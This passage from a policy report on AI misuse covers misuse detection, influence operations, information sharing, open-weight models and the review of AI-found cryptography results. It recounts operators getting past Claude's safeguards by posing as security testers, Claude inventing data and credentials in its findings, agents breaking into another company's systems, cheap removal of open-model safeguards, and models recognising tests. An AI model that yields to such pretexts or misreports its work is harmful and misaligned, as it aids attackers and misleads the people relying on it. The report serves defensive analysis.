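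However, the protection should not block claims for compensation. The aviation system spares a pilot a penalty for an honest mistake, but an injured passenger can still sue the airline. Hugging Face should likewise be able to seek compensation from OpenAI, no matter how quickly OpenAI reported. Companies would then still have some reason to stay quiet, so the law would also need penalties for concealment.

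Small incidents such as the police tip don't need an urgent report to a regulator. An office that received every misdirected web form within 72 hours could easily miss another incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Developers could instead tell the affected organisation as soon as they found a small incident, and report all such cases to a shared database every few months. The Philadelphia police would have received one email, and the database would have given other developers a reason to check what their own agents were submitting.

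## Tracing and stopping people who misuse models

The developers in the agent incidents could read their own test records and work out what had gone wrong. Deliberate misuse by a customer is harder to deal with. The developer has to find a fraudster or spy among hundreds of millions of users. It can then close the account, but any arrest is up to the police, who rarely know what a suspect asked a model to do.

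### From a suspicious account to an arrest

Detection often starts with a classifier that scans conversations for signs of crime. Even an accurate one will mostly flag innocent people, because few users are criminals. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are running frauds or attacks. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 would flag 9,000 offenders and about a million innocent people. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to offenders, so the company could not simply send the whole list to the police.

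Investigators examine the flagged accounts, look for others that seem to belong to the same people, and try to attribute them to a known group. The company also has to decide when to close the accounts. Doing so at once limits the harm but warns the operators, and the company learns nothing more about them. If it watches for a few weeks first, it may identify the whole group, but more people may become victims in the meantime.

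After a ban, the company can warn the targets, other developers and the authorities. Police can seek account records through the courts, and governments can charge suspects or impose sanctions on a foreign organisation. Each of these institutions sees only part of an operation.

| Institution | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests, answers and payment details on its own service | What the user does elsewhere, including with rival models |
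| Target of an attack | Traces in its own systems | Who attacked, and with which model |
| Security company | Similar attacks on several clients | The attacker's legal identity |
| Journalists and social media companies | How a false story spreads; sometimes leaked documents | What the operators asked a model to write |
| Police | Bank, phone and account records, with legal authority | Crimes nobody reports; evidence held abroad |
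| Intelligence agencies | Some communications of foreign states | Most ordinary fraud |

Efforts to prosecute people who misuse models often fail when a case crosses a national border. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network linked to Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the accounts, but to convict anyone, Indonesian police might need victims willing to come forward, records from an American company and help from the Cambodian authorities.

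Operators may return after they are banned. OpenAI (2025) found that Stop News, an influence operation it had reported the year before, was active again. Other operators use several models, so a ban by one developer may delay them only until they switch to another. But their use of a commercial model can also help developers detect them. In 2025 OpenAI caught someone using ChatGPT to develop malicious software, and its industry partners took down the online repository that held the software. The security website CISO2CISO quotes OpenAI as saying that the attempt to work faster had also helped the company find the operation early.

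### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. The operators of both groups hid behind people or organisations that looked independent.

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They controlled a research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees wrote much of the centre's material. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

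The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, including campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. But the operators had reason to impress their superior, and OpenAI found that in some reports they exaggerated their successes or took credit for events in which they had no part. OpenAI therefore had to check their claims against what had appeared in public.

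OpenAI partly confirmed one of the operators' claims. The operators said they had posed as education officials and persuaded schools in Lima, Peru, to hold events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They said they had then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the articles existed and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

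The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The number rose after war broke out between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

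OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5 on its six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public debate, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials felt the need to rebut some of the operation's false stories. The reach of the Iranian articles is harder to judge. One outlet that published them had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read or believed the articles.

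OpenAI closed the accounts and told the relevant authorities, but it announced no arrests, and the ban probably did limited damage to the Russian operation. The operators lost a tool for translating, editing and writing reports, but they could still pay researchers and email schools without ChatGPT. Publicity may have hurt them more, because the centre's employees and readers could now learn who was behind it. Publicity was less useful in the Iranian case because OpenAI did not name the outlets, so their readers can't tell which articles to distrust.

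OpenAI's attribution also shows the value of outside evidence. In February, journalists at Forbidden Stories published leaked documents about Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. In July, another group of investigators found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The operators OpenAI banned had taken credit for activities linked to Politology and repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the network. But OpenAI couldn't tell whether Politology was responsible, and the investigators hadn't connected the invoices to the banned accounts. The police or OpenAI might be able to settle the question by matching payment records to the invoices.

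### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's best-known case is a spying campaign it detected in mid-September 2025, in which a group used Claude to break into computer networks. The company described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

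The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude overstated its findings, sometimes invented data and claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, passed information to the authorities and improved its classifiers. After that, a government would have to act, but nobody announced an arrest, which is unsurprising if the operators worked for a foreign state.

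Outside experts have good reason to doubt parts of this account, because Anthropic gave them little to check. It named no victims and presented no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It also published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have looked for in their own records. Some of this secrecy is defensible, since victims may not want publicity and details of an investigation can help the suspects. But it means readers have to trust a company that sells AI for cyber defence and benefits if people think its model is powerful and its investigators are vigilant.

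The estimate of Claude's share of the work deserves the most caution. Anthropic based it on the speed and volume of requests, but didn't show the calculation. In one of its examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If the two low figures go together, and the two high ones do too, the person supplied about 3 to 4 per cent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 per cent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people overall. The company also couldn't see work that the operators did without Claude. UK AISI's later tests make it more plausible that a model could do so much by itself, but they don't show that Claude did so in 2025.

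Such investigations have since become routine. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 tracked groups, according to its entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software.

### How companies and governments share warnings

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information, after their experts and lawyers spent a year defining what it should cover (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

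The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. In its *Progress Update*, the Forum reports that members have shared information about security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety procedures. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used the Forum to share signs that Chinese developers were copying their models' abilities, according to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg.

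This shows that companies use the channel, but the April case concerned a threat to their own products. The agreement's definition of a threat, given in *FMF Information Sharing* and the progress update, covers attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, so it may not cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot like any other customer. For such cases, companies also rely on publishing their findings, so that other developers can look for the same operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned to ChatGPT and was using it to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

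Companies can also brief national cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the NCSC in Britain, which can warn possible targets without naming the company that found the threat. The clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409 may help too, although it deals mainly with software flaws. The Forum notes that developers share such information voluntarily, and calls for clearer rules and legal protection (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

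Companies that warn each other about misuse face legal risks. A conversation with a chatbot can contain medical details or the names of innocent people, so passing it on may break privacy law. Rival companies that agree on which customers to refuse could face a competition case. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem, but a shared blacklist would be harder to defend. A company that wrongly calls someone a criminal could be sued for defamation. Victims of misuse could also use a company's warnings as evidence that it had known about a danger.

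The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced some of these risks by protecting companies that share technical signs of an attack. But its protection was temporary and lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress also designed it for cyberattacks, so it does little to protect a company that warns others about a romance scam or a fake journalist. Until a law covers those cases, companies can reduce the risk by sharing patterns of activity without sharing the conversations.

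### When there is no account to ban

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines. None of these measures work in that case, because the developer can't scan the user's requests or close their account. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

In the autumn of 2026, someone used AI agents to attack South Korean banks. By mid-October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). President Lee Jae Myung said AI now let people without special skills hack easily (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

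The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker behind the bank cyberattacks under investigation in Korea probably spoke Chinese, wanted money and relied mainly on DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek could block the attacker from its own servers, but not from a copy of the model running elsewhere. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker had also asked an AI tool to draft a CV for a security researcher in southern China. The birth date didn't match the stated age, so the details may be false. The police had identified 28 internet addresses, most of them used to hide the attacker's real traces.

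The attacker also used models from the Chinese company Zhipu and from xAI. Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so even perfect cooperation among its members might not have revealed anything. But if the attacker used xAI's model through the company's own service, xAI may have records that could help the police.

### The House report on Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them widely. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a joint report on this on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb,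 DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no accusation that the three companies had broken the law.

The chairs compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because people can copy, alter and rename them, and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

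Their 12 recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, systematic tests of Chinese models and a list of the AI components in each product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

The comparison with Huawei is partly right, because a list of components would help a company find a model with a hidden fault, just as it would help find faulty equipment. But when Airbnb runs a model on American machines, it doesn't need to send customers' data to China, and it can inspect the model's parameters. The recommendations would also do little to stop criminals. Requiring federal contractors to stop using DeepSeek wouldn't stop hackers from using it, and an American open-weight model would be just as easy to misuse.

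The chairs' warning about capability is more relevant to misuse. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete cyberattack code about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. That is sensible here, because a bank that takes six months to fix a flaw would still be vulnerable when a model five months behind became able to exploit it.

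### The case for open models

Governments could try to stop developers from releasing powerful weights, but that would hinder a lot of research. The recent studies of single neurons depended on open-weight models, as does much other work outside the leading companies, partly because a downloaded model stays the same between experiments.

Open models are useful to defenders as well. Hugging Face needed one in July to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because commercial models refused its requests. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Users of open models also don't depend on a foreign government's permission, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks after American export controls took it offline in June.

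The economic argument is that open models give customers a choice. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) warns that American firms may otherwise have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that openness helps Chinese developers innovate near the frontier despite having less computing power. In September, Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

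These benefits are a stronger argument for releasing models that add little to what criminals can already do than for releasing a model that can plan and carry out attacks by itself, since a developer can't take it back after discovering the danger. Fewer such models may be released in future anyway. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models won't remain free to download. People could still use the copies they already have.

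### Prosecution, hosting and defence

Prosecutors don't need to know which model a fraudster used, because fraud is illegal with any tool. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 directs the US Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted crimes under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Such prosecutions can deter criminals whom the police can reach, but they do much less against spies protected by their own government or an attacker as well hidden as the one in South Korea.

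Companies that rent out computing power can also help trace and stop misuse. The largest open-weight models run on several expensive chips, which many criminals will probably rent. The hosting company may not monitor what a customer's model is doing, but it has payment records and can cut off a server after a complaint. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Such checks would catch careless criminals, but others would use stolen identities, rent outside the US or run a smaller model on their own computer.

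Better defences work no matter which model an attacker uses or where it runs. In South Korea, regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. The head of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas. The commission is considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI tools to find flaws. Every new connection would also need protecting.

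Banks are hiring specialists and using AI to test their own systems, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). They have a commercial reason to hurry, because demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by about 3 per cent, or 20 trillion won, in the 11 days after the cyberattacks came to light.

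## How experts assessed AI-found results on encryption in late 2026

The South Korean banks, like nearly every organisation online, rely on encryption to stop intruders from reading messages or forging instructions. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption itself. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack that one of its models had found on a mathematical problem underlying two American encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers explained the same day why the standards were still safe, and the responsible American and British agencies agreed within three days.

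That week, US officials also announced that AI companies had privately told them about other weaknesses, in encryption already in use. The officials gave no details, and days later outside experts were still guessing what the weaknesses were.

### Why new encryption uses lattices

Encryption between strangers relies on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to undo. *Securing the Future*, by Chen of the US standards agency NIST, explains that RSA, one of the oldest systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the discrete logarithm problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists.

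NIST opened a public competition for replacements in 2016, according to Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards*. In August 2024 NIST published two lattice-based standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the crossings on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. One hard problem is finding the lattice point nearest to a given spot. ML-KEM uses a version of this problem that looks like school algebra. Solving 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + y = 7 gives x = 2 and y = 3. If someone first changes the 21 and the 7 by small random amounts, the usual method gives the wrong answer. With two unknowns, it is still easy to find the right answer by trying nearby possibilities. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, and nobody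 knows a practical way to find them, even with a quantum computer.

The equations in ML-KEM also follow a repeating pattern, which makes the lattice "structured". A computer can store one row of numbers and generate many more from it, which keeps the public key down to 800 bytes. FrodoKEM, a similar system without the pattern, needs more than 9,600 bytes. Cryptographers have long worried that the pattern might also help an attacker.

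### The four papers

Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a quantum attack that exploits lattice structure. The results in the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

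The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time for lattices of a given rank, which is the number of structured blocks they contain. This means that the number of steps grows faster than polynomially but slower than exponentially with the size of the problem, n. In polynomial growth, n is raised to a fixed power, such as n³. In exponential growth, the number of steps can double each time n rises by one. In quasi-polynomial growth, n is raised to a power that rises slowly with n.

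| Size (n) | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 256 | 17 million | 2 × 10^19 | 10^77 |
| 1,024 | 1 billion | 10^30 | 2 × 10^308 |

At a billion steps a second, a problem of size 64 would take just over a minute with the quasi-polynomial method and almost 600 years with the exponential one.

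The real attack needs many more steps than the table shows, because the number of steps also rises steeply with the rank. For ML-KEM, n is 256, and the table gives 2 × 10^19 steps, or 2^64. If the rank multiplied that exponent by 16, an invented figure, the attack would need 2^1024 steps. NIST's standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping n at 256, but the new algorithm does best as n grows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the number of steps that a higher rank adds.

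### From private briefing to public assessment

Anthropic had handled a similar discovery earlier in the year. In June it told the designers of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, about an attack its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. It published the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. By then the scheme had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

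On 16 November Anthropic shared the lattice results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. It also showed the results to the US government before publication. Members serve in a personal capacity, most work at universities, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA and might be inclined to defend them, but other cryptographers can check the panel's conclusions against the published papers.

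Word of the results leaked before publication, and people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how even the panel's new website, which promised a statement, added to the alarm. A cryptocurrency executive posted a coded fingerprint of the main paper's title, and someone used AI models to guess the title from it.

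The panel released its assessment with the papers on 30 November. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs "vastly more computation" than older attacks on the standards, and even those older attacks are far from practical. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

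CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them quickly replace a scheme that fails.

Woollacott (2026) reported on 2 December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, had concluded that Anthropic's research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and had told organisations to keep to its existing timetable for the switch. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards", but urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch.

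### What the assessment left open

The panel called its assessment initial and expected the attack to improve soon, but didn't know whether the improvements would make the standards any easier to break. It also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Those attacks grew out of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

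Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Its assessment differs from NIST's because NIST was judging the standards as they are now, while Anthropic was looking further ahead. Both judgments matter to a hospital whose records must stay secret for decades. The panel wants NIST to standardise more systems with different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST's third standard from 2024, SLH-DSA, doesn't use lattices, but it only produces signatures.

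Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, thought the lattice result had received too much attention (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Valsorda even found it reassuring, because AI companies were evidently attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best they had found. It would be more reassuring if outsiders knew how hard the companies had tried. The panel has asked the companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

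### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that made some of today's encryption less secure. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning concerned Anthropic's papers.

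The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, clarified this the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned other algorithms. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

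On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about the weaknesses, which researchers at the two companies had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

Experts tried to work out the rest from guidance in which the NSA told operators to remove some algorithms but accepted larger versions of others as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. This conclusion doesn't appear in the guidance, and the government hasn't confirmed it. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, which is based on lattices,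 together with an older algorithm, usually a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right, the security of that traffic depends mainly on ML-KEM, which makes the assessment of lattices even more important.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than it would have been for the lattice attack, which nobody can carry out. Publishing a usable method could help foreign spies before governments and banks have replaced the affected systems. But naming the algorithms would reveal much less than publishing the method, and would let companies know what to replace first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, in the absence of that information, markets were unsettled by a week of conflicting warnings.

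The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's stated confidence appears to cover only the published research. As he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak publicly for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

The institutions also set different timelines for the switch. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switches up by several years, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders can't tell which timeline is right without knowing what the weakness is.

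The next discovery may be harder to assess in public. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing Soghoian, that the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography. The NSA had also proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. A short first look could give defenders time to prepare, but one without a deadline could prevent the open review that the lattice results received.

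### Why the lattice question had a quick answer

The panel assessed whether the new algorithm could break ML-KEM or ML-DSA with fewer computing resources than known attacks. The standards specify every relevant parameter, so the panel could estimate the resources the algorithm would need and compare them with those needed for the older attacks.

Anthropic also published proofs that anyone can check, written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of an argument. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but that is much quicker than checking a long proof by hand. Nobody had to trust Anthropic about the mathematics, and the experts could spend their time on what it meant for security. Knodel points out that a verified proof doesn't settle the security question by itself.

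The new panel drew on an established community of cryptographers. They had spent years attacking the entries in NIST's competition, and they agree on what counts as a break. NIST owns the resulting standards, so it could tell users whether to keep using them, and it can change them if the attack improves.

The undisclosed weaknesses came up in the same week and field, and involved the same agencies. The main difference was that outsiders had no named algorithm or proof to examine, so the community's experts could only make educated guesses.

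### What is missing for language models

Whether an AI agent will break into the wrong company's computers is a much less precise question. The answer depends on the agent's task, tools and instructions, and no standard specifies how rare such break-ins must be. Researchers can't prove a theorem about it either, so they have to rely on tests, which cover a small sample of situations and which the model may recognise as tests.

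Cryptographers can't prove that ML-KEM is secure. They trust it because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it. Testers come to trust a model's safeguards in a similar way. But ML-KEM is a fixed public standard, so each failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. A developer may replace a model within months, and much of the evidence about the old one then no longer applies.

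Experts on language models disagree about basic risks, and most can't examine the leading models' parameters. No agency maintains a standard for how a model should behave. NIST's testing centre can report a fault, but it has no standard to revise or approved replacement to recommend.

Experts could quickly agree on answers to some narrower questions about models. When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June, one such question was whether the reported bypass let attackers do anything they could not do with weaker models. Anthropic answered it by repeating the work on other models. A standing panel with access to the bypass and the models could have made the same comparison and published the result while Fable 5 was still offline.
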